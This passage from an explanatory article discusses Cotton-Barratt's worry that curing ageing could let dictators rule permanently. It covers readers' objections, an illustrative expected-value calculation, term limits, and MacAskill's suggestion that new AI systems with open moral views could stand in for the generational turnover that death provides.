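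Readers replied that Cotton-Barratt overestimated the danger from dictators, and one pointed him to Sandberg's work, which suggests that the average dictator would gain only about four years. Cotton-Barratt answered that he worried about the exceptions. If 2 percent of dictators could hold a country for 1,000 years, the existing data would probably not show it. Another reader argued that great scientists and humane leaders would also live longer, and that they cooperate better than tyrants. But a tyrant might kill those people first.

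The strongest objection is that people would die waiting for a cure for ageing. Suppose that delaying the cure by 200 years would lead to 10 billion deaths and reduce the risk of permanent tyranny from 0.40 to 0.39 percent. One of Cotton-Barratt's readers made up these percentages as an illustration. The delay would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing tyranny, so it would save lives on balance only if permanent tyranny meant the loss of more than 100 trillion lives. Many longtermists think the future could contain far more people than that. Someone who gives more weight to people alive today, or who thinks the delay would do nothing to prevent tyranny, would reject the delay.

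Some of the benefits of turnover might also survive a cure for ageing. Old age damages memory, concentration and creativity, so if older people are less open to new ideas, that may be partly because their brains have aged rather than because they have held their views for so long. A cure might make them more open. It would probably do less to help newcomers who are deterred from challenging stars, since the stars they avoided challenging were still active and often well under 70.

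Term limits would also let power change hands without anyone dying, by removing immortal presidents, judges and heads of research institutes from office. Cotton-Barratt likes the idea but doesn't expect societies to adopt it. He suspects that an ideal society would have immortality, but that ours would be better off without it for now. Term limits would be harder to enforce if nobody died. A country that elected a new president every ten years would have 50 living former presidents after five centuries, each with allies and time to plan a return to power.

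Open debate might replace another part of what death does. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views against opponents, which a dictator never has to do. He also suggests that progress may require new beings whose makers don't push them too hard towards the moral views of the day. Developers could create such beings without anyone dying, by training new AI systems from scratch and leaving some of their moral views open. But the developers would have to accept that these successors might disagree with them.
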